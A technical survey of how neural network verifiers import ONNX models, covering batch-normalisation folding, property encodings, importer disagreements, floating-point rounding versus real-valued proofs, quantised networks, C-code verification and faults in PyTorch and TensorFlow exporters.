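Folding batch normalisation into the linear layer before it gives another linear layer, with weight W′ = γW/√v and bias b′ = γ(b − m)/√v + β. With W = 3, b = 1, γ = 2, β = 0.5, m = 1 and v = 4, the folded layer is 3x + 0.5. At x = 1, the original linear layer gives 4 and batch normalisation turns that into 3.5, which the folded layer gives directly. In a convolution, the same calculation applies to each output channel. Neurify and Marabou had no rule for batch normalisation in 2021, and folding let them accept networks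 that use it.

Shriver and colleagues' formula above uses √v, but ONNX defines batch normalisation with √(v + ε), where ε prevents division by zero and is 0.00001 by default. With ε included, the weight is 3 · 2/√4.00001, or about 2.99999625. The bias stays at 0.5 because b equals m here. At x = 1 the output is therefore 3.49999625 instead of 3.5, so the property "y is at least 3.499998 when x = 1" holds for the layer folded without ε but fails for the layer in the file.

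The error grows as the variance shrinks. If v and ε are both 0.00001, leaving out ε makes the weight 41% too large. The published formula may simplify what DNNV's code does, but a developer who implemented it as printed would verify a slightly different network.

Even the correct formula is exact only in real-number arithmetic, because the folded layer does fewer operations and rounds at different points. In 32-bit arithmetic with x = 0.000000015, the original steps give exactly 0.5, and the folded layer gives about 0.50000006.

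### Moving the property into the network

MIPVerify accepts only robustness properties, and Reluplex accepts only properties that confine the output to a region. DNNV builds other properties into the network so that these verifiers can check them.

DNNV first negates the property to describe a violation, then splits this description into cases, each a list of linear inequalities on the outputs. For each case, it adds two layers to the end of the network. The first has one ReLU per inequality, which gives 0 if the inequality holds and a positive number otherwise. The second adds these numbers to get a score for "no violation" and gives "violation" a constant score of 0. An output violates the property only if every inequality holds, in which case both scores are 0. The verifier then has to prove that the "no violation" score is always higher.

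In the clothing example, a violation is an image that the network classifies as a coat but scores lower for "pullover" than for "sneaker". With ten classes, classifying an image as a coat requires nine inequalities, one for each other class, and the comparison of pullover and sneaker is the tenth. DNNV therefore adds ten ReLUs, and the verifier receives an ordinary two-class robustness problem.

The method handles only inequalities of the form "at most", so DNNV replaces "less than b" with "at most b′", where b′ is the largest number below b that the computer can represent. For the example property "y is at most 1.5", the condition for a violation changes from y > 1.5 to y ≥ 1.50000012 in 32-bit arithmetic. This makes no difference if the network's outputs are 32-bit numbers, since none lies between 1.5 and 1.50000012. However, a verifier that computes with real numbers would wrongly report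 the property as proved for a network whose maximum output is 1.50000005.

### What the DNNV study counted

Shriver and colleagues collected 19 benchmarks used by the developers of the 13 verifiers and checked which verifiers could run which benchmarks. They excluded 24 of the 247 possible pairs because the benchmark contained activation functions that the verifier could not handle at all. Of the remaining 223 pairs, 68 (30%) worked without DNNV and 166 (74%) worked with it. Planet went from running 5 benchmarks to 16, and nnenum from 1 to 13.

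In this study, a verifier "supports" a benchmark if it can run on that benchmark. With DNNV, this means DNNV can simplify, reduce and translate the problem into a form the verifier accepts. The count of supported benchmarks does not show how many properties a verifier could decide in a reasonable time, or whether its verdicts were correct. It also gives every benchmark equal weight, although one has 10,000 properties and five networks and another has 250 properties and one network.

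The choice of benchmarks also favoured the tools, because every benchmark came from research on one of the 13 verifiers and so suited at least one of them. The study is good evidence that formats and minor operators had kept verifiers from problems they could otherwise at least have attempted. It is much weaker evidence about networks from industry, where a missing operator may have no equivalent among the common ones.

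### From ONNX to logical formulas

DNNV translates networks for specialised verifiers. Two years earlier, *CAMUS* (Girard-Satabin, Chihani and colleagues, 2019) introduced ONNX2SMT, which was designed to let general-purpose SMT solvers such as Z3 and CVC4 work on neural networks. ONNX2SMT first converts the ONNX file to an internal graph called NIER (Neural Intermediate Representation), where rewriting rules can modify the network. It then writes the graph out in SMT-LIB, and the user adds the property to be verified by hand.

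SMT-LIB has no tensors, so ONNX2SMT has to give every element its own variable. In this style, the worked network becomes:

```
(assert (= z_0 (- x_0 x_1)))
(assert (= z_1 (- (+ x_0 x_1) 1)))
(assert (= h_0 (ite (> z_0 0) z_0 0)))
(assert (= h_1 (ite (> z_1 0) z_1 0)))
(assert (= y_0 (+ h_0 h_1)))
```

Here "ite" means "if, then, else", and the two lines that use it define ReLU. The formulas have a precise mathematical meaning and contain no operator names, so a solver can process them without supporting ONNX. But that meaning depends on the translator. If the translator gets an operator wrong, the formulas will describe a different function from the original model, and the solver's results will apply to that function even if its reasoning is correct.

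The variables in the formulas are real numbers. ONNX2SMT writes each weight as a fraction exactly equal to its binary value, such as −5585077/33554432, whose denominator is 2²⁵, but the formulas leave out the rounding that occurs when hardware adds and multiplies.

The sample output in *CAMUS* shows how easily a translation can go wrong. It should include part of a matrix product, which multiplies each input by its own weight and adds the results. In the printed formula, the brackets instead multiply one input by the sum of a weight and all the remaining terms, so the whole expression is 0 whenever that input is 0. The error could be a misprint or a bug in an early version of the tool. The paper reported no experimental results that could have exposed it.

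NIER has a descendant in CAISAR (2024), a platform that sends one specification to several verifiers. CAISAR added a translation from ONNX to SMT-LIB in June 2023. Version 1.0, from December of that year, listed 18 operators, 16 of them with ONNX names, and described them as "inspired by" ONNX's documentation. The documentation of version 4.0 states more precisely that an operation that shares its name with an ONNX operator follows ONNX's IR version 8 and opset 13.

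Naming an opset identifies the definition of each operator, but opset 13 is now old. The current ONNX release has opset 28, and STMicroelectronics' *MCU* guide already covers parts of opset 27 for an importer that serves small chips. CAISAR's representation is also simpler than ONNX's. Each node returns a single value, so one node can't represent an operator such as Split, which cuts a tensor into several pieces. Version 2.0 added RandomNormal, which generates random numbers. A network that uses it may give different outputs for the same input, but verification usually relies on each input having one fixed output.

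Since version 2.0, CAISAR has also read NNET files into its representation and written the representation back out as ONNX. Most verifiers accept only one network, so to check a property that involves several, CAISAR merges the networks and parts of the specification into a single ONNX file. It records in the file's documentation field that CAISAR generated it. To trust the verifier's result, a user has to trust CAISAR's importer, its editing of the graph, its exporter and the verifier's own importer.

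### Importing through MATLAB

NNV runs inside MATLAB, a commercial environment for numerical computing. Its first version had a separate translator for ONNX, which Manzanas Lopez and colleagues replaced with MATLAB's own loader in version 2.0. NNV's current guide, *ONNX & VNNLIB Support*, recommends converting the ONNX file to MATLAB's network format first, then converting that to NNV's format with the function matlab2nnv. It also describes a direct converter, onnx2nnv.

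The recommended route requires the user to tell MATLAB what each dimension of the input means. "BC" stands for batch and channels, "BCSS" for batch, channels and two spatial dimensions, and "BCSSS" adds a third spatial dimension. An ONNX file gives an input's shape but may not specify which dimension holds the colours. The sizes make this obvious for a shape like 1 × 3 × 32 × 32, but not for 1 × 3 × 3 × 3, where a wrong label could pass a size check and still rearrange the pixels. Part of the model's meaning then depends on a setting that appears in neither the ONNX file nor the property.

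MATLAB users can now avoid this conversion by using a different verifier. MathWorks' *Verify VNN-COMP Benchmark for ACAS Xu Neural Networks Using α,β-CROWN* shows how to check the ACAS Xu networks "in native ONNX model format", a feature added in R2026a.

### Marabou's equations

ONNX is now Marabou's main network format, and Wu and colleagues expect to phase out NNET and TensorFlow files. In the July 2026 tutorial *Verification of DNNs with Marabou*, Isac runs the tool on an ONNX file and a VNN-LIB file.

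The importer turns the graph into numbered variables, linear equations, bounds and activation constraints. The worked network needs seven variables, for its two inputs, the two ReLU inputs, the two ReLU outputs and the network's output. Three equations and two ReLU constraints connect them.

This representation loses the layers, which Marabou needs for its faster methods of computing bounds. A later component tries to reconstruct the layers from the equations. If it succeeds, Marabou can use those methods even on a problem that was never an ONNX file. Wu and colleagues describe a job scheduler called Decima, whose graph neural network is difficult to express in ONNX. Researchers wrote its equations by hand through Marabou's Python interface. Others did the same for networks with integer arithmetic, which PyTorch could not save as standard ONNX. Writing the equations by hand allows Marabou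 to verify such models, but it leaves no shared file that another verifier could use to check the result.

Marabou can also produce a certificate for an "unsat" answer, which a separate checker can examine. In one experiment, it produced certificates for 113 of 180 ACAS Xu problems. A certificate shows that the equations and constraints have no solution, but not that they match the ONNX file, because the proof covers only the steps after import.

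### How α,β-CROWN reads a file

The winner of recent competitions converts an ONNX file to a PyTorch model with its own version of onnx2pytorch, then passes the model to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes the bounds. According to auto_LiRPA's *Custom Operators*, the library identifies operations by their ONNX names and matches each name to a piece of code called a Bound class. A model that started in PyTorch therefore goes to ONNX, back to PyTorch, and then into a graph with ONNX names.

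To add an operator, a developer writes the ordinary calculation, gives it a name that the library can recognise, writes a Bound class and links the name to the class. The verifier then has two definitions of the operator. One computes an output from an input, and the other computes bounds on the output from bounds on the input. The two definitions must be consistent with each other and with ONNX.

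The converter onnx2pytorch has a debugging mode that compares every intermediate result with ONNX Runtime's, which helps developers find the node where a conversion goes wrong. But this mode checks only the network's computed values, not the verifier's bounds. If a developer wrote the upper bound for ReLU on inputs between −1 and 1 as z/2 instead of (z + 1)/2, the two incorrect bounds in the worked network would add up to x1 − 1/2. The verifier would then wrongly report that y is at most 0.5, when its true maximum is 1. Every comparison with ONNX Runtime would still succeed because the code that computes outputs would be correct.

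### When importers disagree

An importer has to implement many small rules. In ONNX's *MaxPool*, for example, the formula for the output size depends on whether the node gives the padding as numbers or asks for automatic padding. For a row of five numbers with a window of two and a step of two, no padding gives two outputs, while automatic padding that sets the output size to the input size divided by the step, rounded up, gives three. The importer must also handle windows with gaps and a setting that rounds the output size up instead of down.

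Marabou has had two ONNX importers, one in C++ and one in Python. An entry in Marabou's *Issues* from February 2024 describes a discrepancy between them on a test file for MaxPool, and an earlier report concerned how they treated networks with constant outputs. Since these importers differed even within one project, importers written by different teams are unlikely to agree everywhere. Most verifiers have only one importer, so their developers have to look for mistakes by comparing it with a runtime.

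In April 2023 a developer asked for "much more rigorous checking" of ONNX attributes when Marabou reads a file. An attribute is easy to overlook if it usually keeps its default value. For example, an importer that ignores Gemm's scaling factor alpha will load a node correctly when alpha is 1, the default, but will otherwise silently load a different function. Rejecting any attribute the importer does not implement is safer, although the tool can then open fewer files.

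Marabou's Python documentation, which Isac calls outdated, describes a function for finding such errors. The function evaluates the network on a chosen input with both Marabou and ONNX and returns the difference for each output. Such tests can find mistakes, but they cannot show that an importer is correct for every model and input. Proving that the importer's rules match ONNX's would require a mathematical definition of each operator, which ONNX's prose does not supply.

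## Proofs over real numbers and programs that round, 2020 to 2026

Even if an importer reads every operator correctly, the verifier and the deployed program can compute different functions. Most verifiers treat the model's arithmetic as exact arithmetic over real numbers, but the deployed program uses floating-point numbers and rounds after almost every operation.

A 32-bit floating-point number holds about seven decimal digits. Near 100,000,000, neighbouring numbers are 8 apart, so adding 1 has no effect, and the order of operations changes the result:

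```
(100,000,000 + 1) - 100,000,000 = 0
(100,000,000 - 100,000,000) + 1 = 1
```

Over the real numbers both lines give 1, because real addition is associative. Floating-point addition is not.

The order of addition also matters in the worked network, whose second ReLU receives x1 + x2 − 1. The table shows the 32-bit results for x1 = 1 and x2 = 0.00000005.

| Order of additions | Input to the second ReLU | Output y |
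|---|---|---|
| (x1 + x2) − 1 | 0 | 0.99999994 |
| x1 + (x2 − 1) | 0.00000006 | 1 |
| (x1 − 1) + x2 | 0.00000005 | 1 |

Over the real numbers, y is exactly 1 whenever x1 = 1, so a verifier can correctly prove that y is at least 1 for those inputs. A program that adds the terms in the first order violates this property. The ONNX file gives the data type and the formula for Gemm but not the order of the additions, so all three programs implement the file correctly. In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) name this gap as one reason one ONNX file can give inconsistent results on different platforms.

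### Where the differences come from

| Source of variation | What it changes |
|---|---|
| Parallel summation | How the processor groups the terms of a sum, and so where it rounds |
| Choice of convolution algorithm | The whole sequence of multiplications and additions |
| Layer fusion | The number of roundings, and the weights if the runtime merges them |
| Fused multiply-add | a·b + c rounds once instead of twice |
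| Approximations of exp and tanh | The last digits of the result, which depend on the maths library |

Fused multiply-add can change a result from zero to non-zero because it rounds once instead of twice. If a = 1 + 2⁻¹², then in 32-bit floating-point arithmetic a·a − (1 + 2⁻¹¹) is 2⁻²⁴ with fused multiply-add and 0 without it.

On Nvidia's graphics processors, repeated runs with the same hardware, software and input shapes normally add numbers in the same order. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) explains that the processor divides a matrix product into tiles. The hardware fixes the order of additions inside the smallest tiles, and the software fixes it at every level above. The paper reports one exception, in some code that converts integers back to floating point, where parallel threads add to a shared total in an unpredictable order. Most of the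 variation in order could in principle be recorded, but an ONNX file has no field for it.

Schlögl, Hofer and Böhme (2023), in *Causes and Effects of Unanticipated Numerical Deviations in Neural Network Inference Frameworks*, compared 75 platforms. They traced the deviations on ordinary processors mainly to differences in the use of instructions that process several numbers at once. On graphics processors, the main cause was the software's choice of convolution algorithm at run time. In one example, two Intel processors label a picture "shirt" with a confidence of 0.50000011, while an AMD processor labels it "coat" with 0.49999996. For a less ambiguous picture, the confidence differs by only 0.00000002 and the label stays the same.

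Rounding can also break a mathematical property of a single function. Over the real numbers, SoftSign, x/(1 + |x|), never decreases as x grows. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit arithmetic it falls from 0.9375 to about 0.93749994 when x rises from 15 to about 15.000003.

### Proofs that fail when the network runs

*Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) lists α,β-CROWN, Marabou, NeuralSAT, nnenum, CORA and NNV among the verifiers that assume real arithmetic. They assume it for their own calculations as well as the network's, although they too run on hardware that rounds. VNN-LIB 2.0 has a "real" type that can make this assumption explicit, but declaring it does not make the deployed program compute in real arithmetic.

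Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested whether proofs over real numbers still hold when the network runs in floating point. They used MIPVerify on small image classifiers and ran the same networks with five implementations of convolution available in PyTorch. They searched for images that MIPVerify had proved robust but for which the running network changed its answer within the permitted distance. They found such images for every implementation, in 82 of 320 cases overall. Winograd convolution, a fast method with larger rounding errors, failed in 32 of 64 cases, and the other implementations failed in between 8 and 18 each. The search deliberately targeted inputs where the proof had almost no margin, so these are not failure rates for ordinary images.

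Zombori, Bánhelyi and colleagues (2021), in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*, showed that a dishonest supplier can design a network that passes MIPVerify but contains hidden behaviour that appears when it runs. The difference between the proved and the actual output can be arbitrarily large. They argue that researchers had left the object of verification undefined, and that it should be the network as computers evaluate it, in floating point and with any order of additions that an implementation might use.

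A verifier can account for rounding errors in its own calculations by rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up. This does not cover errors that arise when the deployed program adds numbers in a different order. For (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1, the method gives a range containing only 1, which is correct over the real numbers. A program that computes (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 in 32-bit floating point outputs 0, which is outside that range.

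Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) examined this mismatch in *No Soundness in the Real World*. They distinguish theoretical soundness, where the bounds contain the exact real-valued output, from practical soundness, where the bounds contain every output the deployed program can produce. To test verifiers for practical soundness, they built networks whose behaviour depends on details of the execution environment, such as the order or precision of the arithmetic. Every verifier they tested could be made to give wrong results, including those with theoretically sound bounds. A proof therefore needs to specify which execution environments it covers. Because the networks were deliberately hostile, the result does not show how often an ordinary trained network would fail.

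### Whether the errors are too small to matter

Murray tested whether a difference in the seventh digit matters in practice on three image classifiers, using a formally verified certifier that computes in exact fractions and so makes no rounding errors itself. At the distances normally used for these networks, a search found no image that refuted a proof about an ordinary test image. It did find false proofs at distances between about 0.00000004 and 0.000002, which are too small to be of practical interest.

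Murray then altered the weights in a way that barely changed the networks over the real numbers but made their rounding errors about a million times larger. The digit classifier's accuracy fell from 98.40% to 98.33%. The certifier still approved 9,549 of the 10,000 test images at the normal distance, and the search found counterexamples to 24 of these approvals. For the other two altered classifiers, it found counterexamples to 204 and 370 approvals. The true numbers may be higher because the search could miss counterexamples.

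The reply is therefore right about most inputs to normally trained networks, and a property that holds by a wide margin will usually still hold after rounding. But a proof has to hold for every input, and a real-valued verifier never checks whether the rounding errors are small. Measurements on test inputs, such as the error budgets recorded for avionics models, do not show that the errors are small for every input either.

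### Proofs that leave room for rounding

Verifiers can include rounding in the proof. Murray's method starts with the margin m(x), the amount by which the winning class's score exceeds another class's score. If this margin can change by at most L times the distance between two inputs, and m(x) > L·ε, then the winning class keeps the higher score for every input within ε of x. This guarantee holds only when the scores are computed in exact real arithmetic.

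Let m̂ be the margin between the scores that the program computes. Suppose it differs from m by at most E₁ at x and by at most E₂ at every input x′ within ε of x. Then

m̂(x′) ≥ m(x′) − E₂
≥ m(x) − L·ε − E₂
≥ m̂(x) − E₁ − L·ε − E₂.

If the last line is positive for every competing class, the program gives the same answer throughout the region. For example, with m̂(x) = 0.5, L = 4 and ε = 0.1, the property holds if the two errors total less than 0.1. The method must use the real-valued margin because no constant L works for the rounded program. Rounding can change the output by a fixed amount however close together two inputs are.

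Murray calculates the error bounds from the fact that a 32-bit operation has a relative error of at most u = 2⁻²⁴, apart from tiny terms for numbers close to zero. For a sum of n products, the error is at most (1 + u)ⁿ − 1 times the sum of the products' absolute values. This holds for any order of additions, so the proof works even though ONNX does not specify the order. The method also checks that no number becomes too large for the 32-bit format.

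For the 3,072 inputs of Murray's CIFAR-10 network, which takes small colour photographs, the factor is about 0.00018 in 32-bit arithmetic. In 16-bit arithmetic, where u is 2⁻¹¹, it is about 3.5. The possible error is then larger than the numbers being added, so the tool does not certify the network.

The table shows the percentage of test inputs that Murray's tool could certify. For the last column, the tool also ran the network in 64-bit arithmetic to tighten the bounds on the 32-bit errors.

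| Test set | Real-valued check | Allowing for rounding | Using 64-bit measurements |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, digits | 95.74 | 95.50 | 95.65 |
| Fashion-MNIST, clothing | 83.65 | 82.16 | 82.98 |
| EMNIST-ByClass, characters | 86.17 | 85.01 | 85.66 |
| EMNIST-Balanced, characters | 77.75 | 74.06 | 76.24 |
| HIGGS, particle physics | 82.88 | 76.76 | 81.62 |
| CIFAR-10, photographs | 46.12 | 18.90 | 32.95 |

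Allowing for rounding removes few certificates on most of these networks, but more than half on CIFAR-10. The inputs to the CIFAR-10 network are much larger relative to the permitted change, and larger numbers bring larger rounding errors. Network size doesn't explain the difference, because EMNIST-ByClass uses the same architecture.

The verifier ERAN began accounting for rounding earlier, but its error terms accumulate faster. In Murray's comparison, ERAN's 32-bit analysis verified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Even under a more generous calculation that Murray devised, ERAN kept between 1.3% and 70% of its real-valued results on those four.

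Murray's tool handles only fully connected ReLU networks. Its theory does not cover fused operators or specialised hardware code, and extending it to activation functions that round, such as tanh, would need another error term. The machine-checked proof covers the theory but not the Python program that applies it. In *Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification*, Tsao and Talbot use constraint programming to address the same gap between proofs over real numbers and programs that round.

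### Counterexamples that vanish

A verifier that reasons over real numbers can also report a violation that never occurs in the deployed program. For example, a program might compute y = (x1 + x2) − x2, with the property that y is below 1 whenever x1 = 1 and x2 is between 0.00000004 and 0.00000005. Over the real numbers, y is exactly 1 for all these inputs, so each is a counterexample. In 32-bit arithmetic, the program outputs 0.99999994 for all of them and satisfies the property.

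Manino and colleagues checked how often this happened when they translated two VNN-COMP benchmarks from ONNX to C. They ran the competition's counterexamples on the C programs and confirmed a violation for 206 of 208 properties. For the other two, one about a ground robot and one about an oscillator, none of the eleven available counterexamples produced a violation.

Vanishing counterexamples appear to be rare in these benchmarks. One failed counterexample does not prove the property, because another input might still violate it. Manino and colleagues dropped both properties from their collection instead of relabelling them as safe.

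### Quantised networks

Integer arithmetic avoids the problem of order because integer addition is associative as long as no sum overflows. A quantised network stores its weights and intermediate results as small integers, often 8 bits wide, with scales that relate them to ordinary numbers.

ONNX can represent such a network with integer operators like QLinearMatMul and QLinearConv, or with ordinary operators that have QuantizeLinear and DequantizeLinear nodes around them. QuantizeLinear divides by the scale, rounds, adds an offset and clips the result to the integer range. In the second form, a runtime may replace the ordinary operators between these nodes with integer code, so the file does not determine which arithmetic runs.

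The rounding rule matters more in quantized models than in floating point. ONNX rounds halves to the nearest even integer. With a scale of 0.5 and no offset, 1.25 becomes 2.5 and rounds to 2, which represents 1. An importer that always rounds halves up would get 3, which represents 1.5. Deployed software can vary too. *Why can 2 times 3 sometimes equal 7 with Android's Neural Network* (2021) warns that developers who need reproducible results on Android must track driver versions.

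There is little evidence that general verifiers can read ONNX's integer operators. Marabou's constraints for rounding and clipping match the two non-linear steps in QuantizeLinear, but the integer networks that Wu and colleagues describe were given to Marabou as hand-written equations. Mistry, Saha and Biswas take a specialised approach in *An MILP Encoding for Efficient Verification of Quantized Deep Neural Networks*, modelling the integer calculation bit by bit as an optimisation problem.

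Jia and Rinard suggest a way to get exact results from floating-point hardware. If all activations are multiples of s₀ and all weights are multiples of s₁, every exact sum of products is a multiple of s₀·s₁. As long as the hardware's error is less than half of s₀·s₁, rounding to the nearest multiple recovers the exact sum. If s₀·s₁ is 0.01, for instance, a computed value of 0.3731 becomes 0.37. Every implementation then computes the same result as the verifier, but someone has to train the network under these restrictions.

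Verification remains difficult even when the arithmetic is exact. In fixed-point arithmetic, each bit of a sum depends only on the matching bits of the two numbers and a carry. Floating-point arithmetic must first align the numbers. *The Complexity of Verifying Feedforward Neural Networks in Quantised Settings* (2026) identifies this step as the crucial difference. The paper shows that, if the exponent has a fixed width, the memory needed to verify a floating-point network grows at most polynomially, though the running time may still grow exponentially.

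### Verifying the C code

Another approach is to verify the program instead of the graph. The tool onnx2c translates an ONNX file to C code that specifies the order of additions, which the ONNX file leaves open. A software verifier such as CBMC or ESBMC, which models floating-point arithmetic directly, then checks whether any permitted input can cause a violation.

Manino and colleagues built NeuroCodeBench 2.0 to test this approach. It contains 912 C programs, from single activation functions to networks with 170,000 parameters. For most programs they established the right answer by construction or by trying every 32-bit input. For 125 VNN-COMP properties labelled safe, they had to rely on the verdicts of real-valued verifiers. They gave each of eight software verifiers 900 seconds of processor time and 15 GB of memory per program.

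| Software verifier | Correct verdicts | Wrong verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| CBMC | 371 | 121 |
| ESBMC | 162 | 0 |
| Pinaka | 115 | 82 |
| PeSCo | 49 | 10 |
| CPAChecker | 37 | 0 |
| UAutomizer | 36 | 12 |
| 2LS | 14 | 0 |
| DIVINE | 9 | 0 |

Of the tools that gave no wrong verdicts, ESBMC has the best record. Manino and colleagues all help develop it, but they say they treated it as an external tool and made no changes to it for the study. PeSCo's ten errors were false proofs. The wrong verdicts from CBMC, Pinaka and UAutomizer were all false alarms, many of them in programs that call C's mathematical library. The C standard leaves the behaviour of functions such as exp partly to the implementation, so a verifier has to make assumptions about them. When the researchers supplied the code of one implementation of the library, nearly all the false alarms from CBMC and Pinaka on these programs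 disappeared, with almost no loss of correct verdicts.

Network size is a harder limit. On average, the tools solved 42% of the problems on single layers, 3% of those on the VNN-COMP control networks, and none on the networks that estimate probability densities. CBMC was the only tool to solve any of the control problems, and it solved 80 of 296. The networks in these last two groups have only 64 to 512 neurons, while specialised verifiers that use real arithmetic can handle some networks with more than a million. Verifying C code may therefore suit a component of a small controller, but it cannot yet replace ordinary neural network verifiers.

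A successful proof also applies only to the C program that the tool checked. It does not cover the same ONNX file run in ONNX Runtime, which may add numbers in a different order. Even the compiled version of the C program can differ if the compiler introduces fused multiply-adds.

Progress has been uneven. On the same benchmark, the 2024 version of ESBMC gave 162 correct verdicts, and the 2025 version gave 231 correct and ten wrong. The 2026 version gave no wrong answers and solved 114 problems.

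## Faults in the converters, 2022 onward

Rounding mostly affects the last digits of an output, but a faulty converter can write a different function to the file, and the verifier then proves properties of the wrong network. Some of the first evidence of such faults came from compiler testing. *NNSmith* (2022) introduced a program that generates random valid models to test the software that compiles and runs them. The program found 72 new bugs. Ten were in PyTorch's exporter, which it used to convert its models from PyTorch to ONNX.

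### How an exporter works

The PyTorch function torch.max, applied to the rows of a matrix, returns the largest number in each row and its position. The exporter replaces it with two ONNX operators, ReduceMax for the numbers and ArgMax for the positions. Jajal, Kocinare and colleagues (2024) use this example in *Interoperability in Deep Learning* and divide an exporter's work into five stages.

| Stage | What the exporter does | With torch.max |
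|---|---|---|
| Load | Turns the framework's model into a graph | Records one call to torch.max |
| Convert nodes | Replaces each node with ONNX operators | Writes ReduceMax and ArgMax |
| Optimise | Merges nodes and removes unused ones | Deletes ArgMax if nothing uses the positions |
| Write | Saves the graph as an ONNX file | Stores the nodes and their attributes |
| Validate | Checks the file against the specification and may compare its outputs with the original's | Runs both versions on the same matrix |

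When torch.max takes the maximum of each row of a 3 × 3 matrix, it returns a vector of length 3. ONNX's ReduceMax returns a 3 × 1 matrix by default, so the exporter has to set the attribute keepdims to 0. If it doesn't, and the next node adds a vector of length 3, ONNX broadcasts both tensors and produces a 3 × 3 matrix instead of three sums. The file is still valid and runs without an error. The exporter also has to match the opset, since ReduceMax takes the dimension to reduce as an attribute up to opset 17 and as an input from opset 18.

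### What tracing loses

PyTorch's older exporter, documented in *TorchScript-based ONNX Exporter*, traces a run of the model on a sample input. As the 2017 example showed, a trace omits any branch the sample did not take. It also fixes how many times a loop repeats.

Suppose a program halves its input until the result is below 1. With a sample input of 3, the exporter records two halvings, and the file computes y = x/4. A verifier can prove from this file that y is at most 0.75 for every x between 0 and 3. But the property is false for the program, which returns 0.9 when x is 0.9 because it never enters the loop. Comparing the program with the file on the sample input would not reveal the error, since both return 0.75. PyTorch prints a warning when a program branches on a tensor's value during tracing, but it still writes the file.

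### PyTorch's new exporter

PyTorch introduced a new exporter in version 2.1 and added it to the usual export function in version 2.5. PyTorch now recommends it and uses it by default. PyTorch has also deprecated TorchScript, which the older exporter relies on (PyTorch, 2025).

The new exporter relies on torch.export. According to PyTorch's *torch.export-based ONNX Exporter* (2025), torch.export builds a graph of the tensor calculations ahead of time and removes Python's branches and loops, with certain exceptions. It also records the constraints on tensor shapes that make this removal valid for future inputs. For example, if a program treats a single input differently from a larger batch, the graph may contain only the code for larger batches, with a recorded constraint that the batch size must be at least 2.

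No constraint on shapes can justify removing a branch that depends on a tensor's values. At such a branch, torch.export normally stops with an error, and the developer has to rewrite the branch with a special operator that keeps both sides. Exporting the halving program would therefore produce an error instead of a misleading file.

Two settings can still produce a file after such an error. One falls back on the older exporter and has been off by default since PyTorch 2.10. The other is draft export, which builds a graph despite the problems and lists them in a report. Since version 2.9, the exporter has tried draft export only if the user sets an environment variable. A team that wants to verify the result should leave both settings off.

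The shape constraints can still be lost before the model reaches the verifier. An ONNX file can name a variable dimension N, but it has no standard field for stating that N is at least 2. A verifier that sets N to 1 may then analyse a case that the graph does not cover.

Exporters still lack some operators. *Decision models for UAVBench and the viability of edge deployment* (2026) describes a model that the chosen ONNX exporter rejected because the model uses a triangular solve, a method for certain systems of linear equations. For a second model, the researchers rewrote an unsupported attention call by hand. The exported version made the same choices as the original on all ten test questions, but its probabilities differed slightly.

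### What users report

Jajal and colleagues published the first systematic study of faults in ONNX exporters. The bug reports they studied predate PyTorch's new exporter, so the results describe an older generation of software.

One survey invited about 2,200 users of Hugging Face, a website for sharing models, and received 92 valid answers, 39 of them from people who used ONNX. Of the 54 people who answered a question about whether they commonly had problems with ONNX models, 32 (59%) reported problems. Among those 32 people, 19 mentioned crashes and 19 mentioned differences in performance between the original and converted models. Only 16 people described how they dealt with problems in enough detail to classify. Seven of them asked the community for help, and five tested the converted model by running it.

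The researchers then examined 200 resolved issues on GitHub, 100 each for tf2onnx, the TensorFlow exporter, and torch.onnx, the PyTorch one.

| Stage | TensorFlow | PyTorch | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Load | 5 | 6 | 11 |
| Convert nodes | 70 | 78 | 148 |
| Optimise | 14 | 5 | 19 |
| Write | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Validate | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Unclear | 10 | 8 | 18 |

Node conversion accounted for 74% of the 200 issues. Of the 200, 112 (56%) were crashes and 65 (33%) were wrong models, where the exporter produced a well-formed file that computes something different from the original model. Type problems, such as mishandled operators or tensor types, caused 30 of the 65 wrong models, errors in the exporter's algorithms caused 13, and wrong tensor shapes caused 11.

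A crash is obvious, but users have to compare outputs to notice that a converted model is wrong. The true share of wrong models may therefore be higher than a third. The issues also cannot show how often exports fail, because users do not report successful exports.

A smaller share of conversion bugs produced incorrect files in *A First Look at Bugs in LLM Inference Engines* (2025), which examines the programs that run large language models. Of 132 bugs in model conversion, 22 (17%) did so, eight of them without any warning.

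### Tests on real and random models

Jajal and colleagues estimated how often exports go wrong by comparing models' outputs before and after export. They took 1,761 models from Hugging Face that existed in both PyTorch and TensorFlow versions, and generated 3,544 random ones with NNSmith. The real models first had to pass through Hugging Face's own wrapper around the exporters.

| Outcome | Real, TensorFlow | Real, PyTorch | Random, TensorFlow | Random, PyTorch |
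|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models at the start | 1,761 | 1,761 | 1,820 | 1,724 |
| Wrapper failed | 456 | 342 | – | – |
| Exporter failed | 65 | 20 | 800 | 2 |
| ONNX Runtime could not load the file | 19 | 27 | 757 | 741 |
| Outputs differed | 9 | 11 | 220 | 100 |
| Outputs matched | 1,212 | 1,361 | 43 | 881 |

Jajal and colleagues report that 20 of 1,605 real models (1%) and 320 of 3,544 random ones (9%) gave different outputs after export. The 9% figure understates the problem because most of the exported random models never ran. Of the 1,244 that did, 26% gave different outputs. For TensorFlow alone, the share was 84% (220 of 263).

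The test was also easier for the real models, which ran only on the sample inputs that their owners supplied, while each random model ran on 100 random inputs. The real models represent just 112 architectures, and one family can dominate a result. Of the 65 real models that the TensorFlow exporter rejected, 56 were versions of the language model T5. The exporter converted another 183 versions of T5 correctly, and the researchers could not find out why the results differed.

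Still, the tests suggest that exporters usually handle ordinary models well, and newer evidence supports this. Rane (2026), in *One Checkpoint, Four Converters*, converted four image classifiers and a text classifier for several runtimes, including ONNX Runtime and TensorRT. All 34 conversions that kept strict 32-bit arithmetic gave the same top answer as PyTorch on all 7,854 images or 1,938 sentences.

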